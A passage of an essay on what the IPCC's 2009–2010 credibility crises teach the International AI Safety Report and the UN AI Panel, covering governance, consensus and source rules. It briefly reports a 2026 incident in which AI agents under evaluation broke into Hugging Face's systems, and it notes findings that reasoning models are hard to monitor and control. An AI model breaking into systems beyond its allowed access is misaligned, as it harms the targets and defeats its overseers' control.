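# Lessons from the IPCC's credibility crises for international AI risk assessments

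## What happened to the IPCC in 2009–2010, and who assesses AI risk now

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a UN-backed body that periodically produces scientific assessments for the world's governments. These are reports in which experts judge what published climate research shows and how much confidence it deserves; the IPCC does no research of its own. Between November 2009 and August 2010, it faced a series of controversies over private emails between climate scientists, a false statement about Himalayan glaciers, and other passages in its 2007 report. Official inquiries upheld the main scientific conclusions but found much to criticise in how some of the scientists had behaved and how the IPCC worked.

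Comparable assessments of AI now come from two sources. The International AI Safety Report series grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) has 40 experts, appointed by the UN General Assembly in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

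### How the IPCC produces a report

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. It now has 195 member governments, which meet in plenary, set the budget, and elect a chair and a Bureau, a committee of scientists that oversees the work. One working group covers the physical science of climate, a second covers the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and a third covers ways of limiting emissions. Each group writes a volume, and a shorter synthesis report draws the volumes together. The IPCC completed full assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023 and is working on a seventh.

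Governments first approve an outline of each volume. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and the Bureau selects authors from the nominees. The IPCC does not pay these authors; their universities and institutes in effect donate their time. More than 450 lead authors worked on the 2007 assessment, and some 800 others contributed passages.

The authors' first draft goes to outside experts for comment. The second goes to experts and governments, along with a draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials and journalists read. The authors must consider the comments, about 90,000 for the 2007 assessment, and record how they handled them. Review editors from outside the author team check that they have done so.

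Government delegates give the summary its final approval, going through it line by line in a meeting that lasts several days. Lead authors attend to object to any wording that the chapters do not support. The plenary accepts the chapters themselves, which can run to a thousand pages, as a whole and does not debate their text. An error deep in a chapter can therefore survive the most intensive stage of scrutiny, which covers only the summary.

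### The crises of 2009 and 2010

At the start of 2009, the IPCC had a high reputation. It had shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize with Al Gore, the former US vice-president, and its 2007 assessment was the scientific basis for the climate summit due to open in Copenhagen on 7 December.

In November 2009, an intruder copied more than a thousand emails, and many other files, from a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, which helps maintain one of the main records of global temperature. The material spread across the internet from 19 November, and the affair soon became known as Climategate. The police later concluded that the attack had come from outside the university, but never identified a culprit. Several of the correspondents had been IPCC authors, including Phil Jones, the unit's director, so the controversy extended to the IPCC. Critics read the emails as evidence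 that scientists had manipulated data, kept rivals out of journals and evaded requests for information. Jones stepped aside on 1 December, pending an inquiry.

The second controversy, in January 2010, concerned a sentence in the Asia chapter of the 2007 impacts report, which gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. Many of those glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not plausibly melt that fast. In November 2009, a discussion paper for India's environment ministry had disputed the IPCC's account of the glaciers, and Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, had scornfully dismissed it. Journalists then traced the date to a campaign group's report, and it emerged that reviewers had queried the passage in draft. On 20 January the IPCC's leaders expressed regret, conceding that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that the authors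 had not properly applied the IPCC's standards of evidence. The 2035 date was not in the Summary for Policymakers, so the governments' line-by-line approval did not cover it.

**Late January and February 2010.** Newspapers and bloggers now combed the impacts report for more mistakes. What they found was of very uneven quality:

- The report put 55% of the Netherlands below sea level. The right figure is 26%; a further 29% is at risk of flooding from rivers. This was a real error, and a Dutch government agency had supplied the number.
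- The *Sunday Times* attacked a statement that up to 40% of the Amazon forest could react drastically to a small drop in rainfall. The citation was poor but research did support the substance, and in June the newspaper retracted its article and apologised.
- Critics also challenged a warning that harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to half by 2020. Here the complaint was that a thin source had made its way into a prominent summary.

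These cases looked alike to a casual reader in February 2010. One confirmed error had made every later allegation easier to believe, including those that turned out to be wrong.

### What the inquiries found

Three British inquiries examined the CRU emails. On 31 March 2010, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported that it saw no reason to challenge the scientific consensus and considered Jones's scientific reputation intact. However, it criticised the university for supporting a culture of withholding information. On 14 April, a panel led by the geologist Lord Oxburgh found no deliberate scientific malpractice in a selection of the unit's papers, but its members were surprised that researchers who depended so much on statistics had worked so little with professional statisticians.

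The fullest of the three inquiries, led by Sir Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, reported on 7 July. Russell's team concluded that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt, and found no behaviour that might undermine the IPCC's conclusions. But they found a consistent pattern of failing to show proper openness, by both the scientists and the university. They also judged a graph that Jones had prepared for the cover of a 1999 climate statement to be misleading, because it joined tree-ring data to thermometer readings without making that plain. In the United States, Pennsylvania State University cleared its climatologist Michael Mann, another of the correspondents, of research misconduct on 1 July.

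All of these inquiries were open to criticism. The University of East Anglia had set up two of them itself, and the parliamentary committee took oral evidence on a single day, with a general election approaching. Sceptics emphasised both facts. Still, the British inquiries had different members and remits, and they largely agreed that the science held up but that the handling of data and requests for information was poor.

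The Dutch government separately asked PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, to check the regional chapters of the 2007 impacts report and the summary statements drawn from them. PBL published its review on 5 July 2010. It found no errors that would undermine the main conclusions on regional impacts, but it did find some further mistakes and some summary statements whose basis was not clear enough. It also noted that the summaries concentrated on harmful effects without stating that choice. PBL had supplied the faulty sea-level figure, so it was not a detached observer, but its criticisms were specific and anyone could check them against the text.

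On 10 March 2010, Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, and Pachauri jointly asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, led a committee of twelve, which reported on 30 August. The committee, which did not re-examine climate science, judged the assessment process successful overall but recommended fundamental reform of the IPCC's management and changes to its rules on review, sources, uncertainty, conflicts of interest and communication. Member governments began to act on the recommendations in October 2010 and adopted most of them, some in altered form, over the next two years.

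### The bodies that assess AI

Neither AI body copies the IPCC's design. The widest difference lies in who settles the final text.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
| Role of governments in choosing experts | Nominate authors; the elected Bureau selects them | Nominate an advisory panel, which does not write | Appoint all 40 members, from the Secretary-General's list |
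| Who writes | Several hundred unpaid authors | A team of over 30 under the Chair | The 40 members |
| Last word | Governments, line by line, on the summary | The Chair and the writing team | The members, by broad consensus |
| Rhythm | A full assessment every five to eight years | Roughly yearly, with Key Updates in 2025 | Yearly, with thematic briefs in between |
| Latest major output | Sixth assessment, completed March 2023 | Second full edition, February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026 |

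Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Oweke adds that institutions that fail to balance these needs lose their authority. The IPCC gives governments a large say in the final wording of its summaries. Both AI bodies give governments no say in the text and involve them earlier instead, through nominations, appointments or advice.

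### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park wanted a shared account of what was known about the most capable AI systems, and the United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair the work. The UK government still provides part of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. The rest is at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

An interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, appeared in May 2024, shortly before a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. According to the Wikipedia entry *International AI Safety Report*, 96 experts contributed to it.

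Within months, one report a year had proved too slow to keep up with the field. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, gave this as the reason for introducing a shorter format, the Key Update. The first was published on 15 October 2025, according to *First key update* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). It covered advances in "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and new evidence that such systems are hard to monitor and control. The second, in November 2025, covered risk management and technical safeguards. In a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio said the aim was to give decision-makers timely information before the next full edition.

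That edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), in time for a summit in India later that month. It is narrower than its predecessor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that they concentrated on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped subjects such as bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, partly to leave room for the UN AI Panel. No further edition or Key Update appears to have followed by early December 2026.

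Outside specialists read early drafts of the 2026 edition. A consolidated draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel of government and intergovernmental nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate", in the words of Bengio and colleagues, and no government or company had a vote on the result.

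The Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback on the report but did not write it, though its prominence in the series' publicity can suggest otherwise. For the 2026 edition, its members came from the UN, the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and 29 countries, including China but not the United States. The First Key Update, published four months earlier, put the number of countries at 30 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*).

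Responsibility for the text is fairly concentrated. The writing team had full discretion over content, and the report's disclaimer gives the Chair "ultimate responsibility". The disclaimer adds that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any single contributor or any government that supported it. The governments that commissioned the report can therefore cite it without being bound by it. An IPCC summary is different, because governments have approved every line.

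### The UN AI Panel

The General Assembly created the UN AI Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss AI policy. The Panel assesses the evidence and presents it to the Dialogue, which has no power to regulate.

According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, an open call in autumn 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General put forward 40 names, chosen for expertise and for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No country may have more than two members. The 19 women and 21 men serve in a personal capacity and must disclose potential financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. At their first meeting,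 on 3 March 2026, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

The Panel's mandate covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, a far wider scope than the International AI Safety Report currently has. The Panel must give the Dialogue an annual report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it. It may also publish short thematic briefs on subjects it chooses and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which also includes staff from two other UN bodies. According to the UN, the secretariat supports the Panel but does not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

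The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, less than four months after the first meeting, and fed into the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the page that accompanies the release, warns chiefly that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report covers seven domains, from the state of the science to economics, security, human rights and child safety. In its disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claims full discretion over the content and "a broad consensus among its members", but adds that no member need endorse every point. The members call the document a snapshot that they will have to revise, and promise to update it through the year.

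Two thematic briefs have followed. The first, on 21 September 2026, concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision.) In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel concluded that stopping the incident gave no assurance that people can reliably control such agents. The Panel distinguished what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable systems, and did not predict a severe loss of control. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" in time for the annual gathering of world leaders in New York.

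The second brief, on how countries can build AI capacity, came out in November. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* lists it under 20 November, while Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) dates it to 22 November, the eve of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. The brief's main message is that countries can benefit from AI without developing the most advanced models. They can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build narrower ones of their own.

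Bernhard Schölkopf, from Germany, and Teresa Ludermir, from Brazil, sit on the UN AI Panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so the two AI bodies share more than a co-chair. Both reports also describe the same "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence may act too late. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent bodies would be.

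The Panel's first full annual report is due in 2027. It will go to the second Global Dialogue, which meets in New York on 3 and 4 May, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Around that meeting, governments are also to negotiate "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance, for a UN review in September 2027.

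## How far the comparison between climate and AI assessment holds

Proposals for an "IPCC for AI" are older than either AI body. On 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley Park summit, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a new organisation, inspired by the IPCC, to assess the scientific evidence on AI. The seven signatories included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, on Suleyman's website, proposed that computer scientists and researchers lead the panel, not political appointees or diplomats. Governments have a much larger role in the IPCC, so the signatories were drawing on its reputation while adopting little of its structure.

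Later proposals keep other parts of the design. Which parts are worth keeping depends on how similar assessing AI is to assessing climate, and in some respects the two have little in common.

### Where the two fields differ

When the IPCC began work in 1988, physicists had known for more than a century that carbon dioxide traps heat. They disagreed about how much warming would follow, and how soon, but agreed on the mechanism. AI researchers have no such starting point. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) write in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that there is still no scientific consensus on what AI is or what impact it can have. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that some experts expect AI to displace human labour entirely by 2027, while others regard it as an important but normal technology.

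Experts are so divided on AI that readers need to know which views exist and what evidence supports each. This weakens the case for copying the IPCC's pursuit of a single agreed text and reinforces the InterAcademy Council's lesson about uncertainty. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus.

Climate and AI assessments also differ in their access to evidence. Public agencies run most of the satellites and weather stations behind climate science, and researchers publish the results. Much of the best data on advanced AI belongs to the companies that build it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) warns that competition, legal concerns and conflicts of interest could bias what these companies share. It adds that researchers often publish important AI work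 without waiting for peer review.

Assessors of AI who strictly applied one obvious lesson of the glacier affair, to trust journals and suspect everything else, would discard the most current evidence. The lesson about conflicts of interest applies more strongly to AI, since the firms under assessment also supply the evidence. The likely bias also shifts from overstating danger to understating it. The 2035 date came from a campaign group, and campaigners have reasons to stress danger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present their systems' risks conservatively.

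Government review is also less valuable for an AI assessment than for a climate one. Many states employ climate scientists who can comment on an IPCC draft, but most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

AI also changes too quickly for an assessment cycle as long as the IPCC's, which Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts at six to seven years. The UN AI Panel's members cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At the slower rate, task length would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. In one year, it would grow about threefold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster, so even an annual report goes out of date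 quickly.

The IPCC's rounds of review cannot fit into a year, so lessons that call for more stages of checking apply less well to annual AI assessments. Correcting errors after publication matters more, because reviewers in a hurry will miss more of them. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, also question the annual schedule. Participants generally agreed that new evidence should trigger updates to risk models, for instance when a developer releases a much more capable system or investigators document a new kind of attack. The UN AI Panel's brief on the break-in at Hugging Face was an update of this sort, but Oweke points out that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

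The last and probably deepest difference is that climate modellers work from established physics and can compare a model's results for the past century with thermometer readings, while people who estimate AI risk can do neither. Engineers who assess a nuclear plant can list most of the ways it might fail, but Jackson and colleagues argue that this is impossible for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to anticipate have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. With so little data, a small change in an assumption can greatly change the estimate.

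A glaciologist could dismiss the IPCC's claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 with simple arithmetic on the thickness of the ice. No comparable calculation can rule out or confirm a claim that AI systems will acquire some dangerous ability by a given year. AI assessments therefore have less reason than the 2010 controversy might suggest to rely on outside specialists to catch bad numbers. They have more reason to require authors to publish the assumptions behind each estimate, so that critics can test them.

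Climate researchers run several models built on different assumptions and compare the results, a practice that transfers well to AI risk. Jackson and colleagues recommend it. Researchers can be more confident in a result when the models agree, and when they disagree, researchers should investigate the assumptions that cause the difference.

### Who should have the last word

After a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Oxford, Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could be rigorous, fast and inclusive at once. A report needs the support of many governments to lead to action, but each additional government slows the work and brings in subjects of its own. Independent scientists can move faster and tackle uncertain questions, but governments may feel free to ignore their findings.

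They proposed two bodies. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, as at the IPCC. A separate group of independent academics would publish at least once a year, only on the risks of advanced AI. They advised against a purely scientist-led process at the UN because it might dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings.

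The UN AI Panel is more or less what the two-track proposal advised against. The International AI Safety Report is something like the second track, but it lacks the permanent institutional home the proposal called for.

Bommasani's argument about parallel efforts is the best reply to the two-body plan, although he was not writing about it. He argues that such efforts are useful for gathering evidence but can fragment a consensus. If two reports disagreed, each government could cite the one it preferred. Pouget and colleagues themselves concede that if the world could have only one process, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

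The argument for involving governments in an assessment is that they have to act on its findings. In *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) drew on interviews, discussions with IPCC participants and Hughes's long research on the organisation to guide a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance. They conclude that the people who must act on findings need to take part in producing them. They also acknowledge a drawback, which is that governments have reworded some sections of IPCC summaries and removed others during line-by-line approval.

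*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) sought to involve governments while limiting their control over the report. Written at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative while the UN was still negotiating the panel, it proposed a council of 40 member states and a separate committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government. The experts would write the annual report, drawing on half-yearly papers from four working groups, which could also publish on urgent topics at any time. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. A state that disagreed could add a footnote of dissent, much as states attach reservations to treaties.

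The IPCC's governments work by consensus, so a few determined delegations can hold up a sentence for hours. Morse and colleagues thought a yearly report could not work with such delays, and their voting rule would prevent them. But under the Oxford plan, 27 states could also overrule the experts on a question of fact, whereas scientists at the IPCC can veto wording that does not reflect the science.

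In any case, governments did not want such a council. According to Oweke, developing countries sought a modest way for governments to guide the Panel, which richer countries fiercely opposed. The 40 seats went to individuals, and the founding resolution did not define the Panel's rules of procedure.

Velasco and colleagues defend the choice of an independent panel. They have a stake in it, since Lucia Velasco heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat, but they compare it with the records of several older bodies. Their strongest precedent is the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, which evaluates evidence and lets others set standards. They credit this separation with keeping the committee trusted for nearly seven decades. They also point out that government involvement in the IPCC's summaries may soften their content.

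Pouget and colleagues thought the radiation committee a poor model for AI because it studies a fairly stable science, has only 31 member countries and does not address the economic benefits of the technology. An AI assessment would differ in all three respects. Velasco and colleagues cite an international assessment of agricultural science as a warning. More than 400 experts worked on it between 2005 and 2008. The work was rigorous, but economic interests diverged, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result.

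Bommasani would have researchers build consensus themselves. He credits the International AI Safety Report with gathering evidence and recording existing agreement, but says that nobody has the job of creating agreement where there is none. He proposes NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He suggests starting with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of attendees before and after the conference.

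Bommasani responds to the natural objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently as well, and that people with opposed forecasts can still agree on how to measure things. He would begin with narrow questions, such as which safety evaluations deserve trust and whether the computing power used to train a model is a sensible basis for deciding which models a law covers. This is a good reply, but it makes the assessment less ambitious, because researchers who agree on a test may still be far from agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

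Bommasani is less convincing on industry influence. NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for money, and they are well represented among its leaders and attendees. He thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review, where a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from a paper. NeurIPS has no similar way to avoid a conflict with its main funders.

### The case against any IPCC for AI

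Some critics reject the idea of an IPCC for AI altogether. James Broughel, a senior fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, called it a "historic mistake" in *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that the IPCC's reports are too pessimistic and play down both uncertainty and good news. He also argued that official statements from such bodies marginalise sceptics and pressure scientists to conform.

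A longer opinion article carried by Fox News in late 2023 added that the IPCC selects its authors opaquely and lets political representatives shape its final reports. The article also raises two objections specific to AI. The first is that China and the European Union would use seats on a global panel to favour their own firms. The second is that no small group of experts can gather the knowledge scattered among engineers, users and entrepreneurs, a task the article says markets handle better.

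Parts of this case are sound. The Dutch review of 2010 faulted the IPCC's summaries for an unstated emphasis on harm, and groupthink is a fair worry about two AI bodies that share a chair and some of their experts. The complaint about tone has even come from inside the process. Pouget and colleagues record that Ireland's representative dissented from the interim report of May 2024, finding its general tone "excessively negative". However, the report included that dissent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such bodies must silence sceptics.

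The argument about scattered knowledge is a stronger objection to a regulator than to an assessor, and neither AI body can license or ban a model. If the relevant knowledge is spread among thousands of people, that is a reason to collect it, particularly as governments will make laws about AI either way and, without a public assessment, would depend more on the companies' own accounts. The worry about rival governments is stronger, but it applies mainly to a panel whose text governments must approve, and neither AI body gives governments that power.

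### The charge that consensus understates risk

Other critics make the opposite complaint to Broughel's, that the IPCC is too cautious. According to Jackson and colleagues, its consensus structure has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and its reports have understated the pace of climate change. They expect an AI body to face similar pressure. This point comes from their workshop, and they do not test it.

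Bommasani, citing work by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) and Anthony Patt (1999), describes how understatement can arise without any pressure. Authors agree most easily on numerical estimates of expected outcomes. They disagree about extreme possibilities, so these get less space in the text or are left out.

The summary of the IPCC's 2007 assessment, for example, projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because published research offered no sound basis for an estimate. The summary stated the omission, but a reader who remembered only the range would have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case. The assessment may well have understated the danger from the ice sheets, even though it overstated melting in the Himalayas. The charge that the IPCC understates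 risk fits ice and sea level better than average global temperature, where its projections have held up fairly well.

Broughel and those who hold the opposite view can therefore both be partly right, because authors may choose alarming examples in a chapter on impacts and still agree on a cautious range for the headline projection.

For AI, the second danger looks greater than it was for climate. Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a search for consensus would remove those first. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also warned that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a fraction of the ways things could go wrong. A lower bound can help a government compare safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

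Consensus can weaken what a report says about responsibility as well as its estimates of risk. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, objects that the UN AI Panel's preliminary report treats language models as independent operators instead of products. This is somewhat unfair, since the Panel does describe how few companies and countries control the technology. But the article is right that countries without their own AI research capacity may have little besides the report to rely on.

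The lessons of the 2010 crisis are one-sided when applied to AI. A journalist could find, quote and disprove the 2035 date for the loss of Himalayan glaciers. When a report omits a serious risk, there is no sentence to quote, and nobody has to apologise. A team that studied only the glacier error would learn to cut every claim it could not fully document. Because companies hold so much of the documentation on AI, those cuts would mostly make the risks look smaller.

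Reviewers can help prevent severe outcomes from being left out if they are asked to look for omissions as well as errors. Authors can list the severe outcomes they considered, explain why any are missing from the summary, and label an estimate as a lower bound when it is one. Morse and colleagues suggest a norm of including every credible position, which would help. But someone still has to decide which positions are credible, and a panel whose members share one outlook could exclude other views by judging them not credible.

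## Admitting evidence that has not been peer reviewed

Checking sources could have stopped the IPCC's glacier error without a rule that assessments may cite only peer-reviewed research. Such a rule can seem natural because the IPCC took its 2035 date from a campaign group, but several writers had repeated the date before the IPCC's authors did, and any of them could have looked up the source they relied on.

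### How the 2035 date reached the IPCC

In the sentence after the 2035 claim, the 2007 Asia chapter stated that the glaciers' total area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. It cited a 2005 report by WWF, the conservation organisation, on glaciers in Nepal, India and China.

The two sentences contradict each other, since glaciers that have disappeared do not cover 100,000 square kilometres. They also conflict with the opening of the same section, which gives the area of the Himalayan glaciers as three million hectares, or 30,000 square kilometres. An editor with no knowledge of glaciers could have caught both problems. An editor who opened the WWF report would have found a third, because WWF gave the date in a quotation, which it attributed to a 1999 study by a working group of the International Commission on Snow and Ice.

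That study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. WWF had relied on press coverage, including a June 1999 article by Fred Pearce in *New Scientist*. If WWF had obtained the study, the claim would have gone no further than a draft in 2005.

Pearce had interviewed Syed Hasnain, the Indian glaciologist who chaired the working group, and reported that glaciers in the central and eastern Himalayas could vanish by 2035. Anyone checking that report should have asked Hasnain for the calculation behind the date. In January 2010, Hasnain said the remark had been speculative. By the time the claim reached the IPCC, it had widened to cover the whole of the Himalayas.

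The 2035 date may come from an older source. In a 1996 report for UNESCO, the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov estimated that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. The IPCC gave the same two areas, so somebody almost certainly misread 2350 as 2035 and mistook a global estimate for a Himalayan one. The Indian magazine *Down to Earth* printed wording close to the IPCC's, with the year 2035, in April 1999. Nobody has established whether Hasnain's date came from the same mistake. Anyone who compared the magazine with Kotlyakov's report would have seen that both the year and the region were wrong.

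None of these checks took much effort or required a journal. Whether a claim was sound also didn't depend on the type of document it cited. The IPCC's statement about the Amazon forest also cited a WWF report, but research supported the statement.

### The IPCC's rules before and after 2010

The IPCC already had rules for grey literature, meaning material that has not been through academic peer review, such as government, company and campaign reports. Under the procedures in force in 2007, authors were to use peer-reviewed and internationally available literature as far as possible. They could use other sources if they assessed the quality and validity of each one and sent copies of unpublished material to the leaders of their working group. They also had to mark such sources in the reference list.

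The Asia chapter therefore broke an existing rule by failing to assess the WWF report. This was not unusual. The InterAcademy Council's committee searched the 2007 assessment and found that few of its many unpublished or unreviewed sources were marked as such.

The committee did not recommend a ban on sources that had not been peer reviewed, and the figures it cited help to explain why. Two Swedish researchers, Andreas Bjurström and Merritt Polk, had analysed about 14,000 references in the IPCC's previous assessment, from 2001. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in the volume on physical science, 59% in the volume on impacts and 36% in the volume on limiting emissions. Physicists publish mainly in journals, but much of what is known about energy use, the cost of flood defences and farming in poor countries is in reports by governments, companies and aid agencies.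 A journals-only rule would have excluded about a sixth of the references in the first volume and nearly two-thirds of those in the third.

The committee asked instead for stricter enforcement, more specific guidance on judging grey literature, a list of unacceptable sources, and clear marking of unreviewed sources. In May 2011 member governments adopted a revised procedure that met most of these requests. It gives priority to peer-reviewed work and places an "extra responsibility" on authors who use anything else. It rules out blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications of results, and generally rules out newspapers and magazines. The IPCC had previously required authors to mark unreviewed sources in the reference list, but they had ignored the rule, and the revised procedure dropped it instead of enforcing it.

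The revised procedure would not have excluded the WWF report, because authors may still cite reports by non-governmental organisations. It would have excluded *New Scientist*, which the IPCC's authors never cited. A rule about types of source applies only to the documents in the reference list, so a claim from a magazine interview can still enter an assessment through a permitted report that repeats it. Only the duty to assess each source addresses the glacier error, and the IPCC already had that duty in 2007.

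Al Khourdajie (2025) notes in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* that grey literature remains part of the IPCC's work. He also reports that the studies cited in the IPCC's first assessment equalled 60% of the climate studies in a major index of journals, while those cited in the sixth equalled about 15%. Even among journal articles, then, IPCC authors must now leave out far more than they use, and peer review does little to help them choose.

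### The source criteria of the International AI Safety Report

The IPCC's ban on blogs would immediately cause problems for an AI assessment. AI researchers usually release their work as preprints, papers made public before or without peer review. Developers write their own system cards, which describe a new model's testing and risks. When criminals or spies misuse a model, the public often learns of it from a threat report on the developer's website. Outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, publish many of their results as blog posts.

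The writers of the first International AI Safety Report met this problem in 2024. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim report, conceded that not all of its sources were peer reviewed but promised to cite "only high-quality sources". It listed six criteria for them:

- The work makes an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages comprehensively with the existing literature and interprets it accurately.
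- It discusses possible objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and discusses the choice of them critically.
- It makes its limitations clear.
- It has been influential in the scientific community.

The six criteria describe a good academic paper fairly well, so they are a poor guide to the sources that cause the difficulty. Few system cards discuss objections in good faith or engage with other people's research, but the interim report cites several of them, as well as product pages for image generators and chatbots. The influence criterion also counts against new findings, which nobody has had time to use yet. A company's study of its own product could meet all six criteria, because none of them concerns independence.

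The writers put an asterisk beside any reference that an AI company published, and beside any preprint with at least half of its authors at AI companies. The asterisk appears in the text as well as in the reference list, so readers see it next to the claim that the reference supports.

The introduction to the 2026 edition no longer includes the six criteria, but the asterisk remains. Bengio and colleagues instead describe how the strength of the evidence varies. They consider it robust for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. For others, particularly those that depend on future capabilities, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. This is more useful to a policymaker than a general promise of quality, but a critic who thinks the writers have used a bad source no longer has a published standard to hold them to.

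The asterisk also has a gap, because Bengio's team defined it in 2024 to cover company preprints but not papers by company researchers that a journal or conference has accepted. The 2024 report cites the conference version of a well-known Google paper on image recognition without an asterisk, while the 2026 report cites the preprint of the same paper with one. The researchers had the same employer in both cases, though peer review may have improved the paper.

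### The UN AI Panel's references

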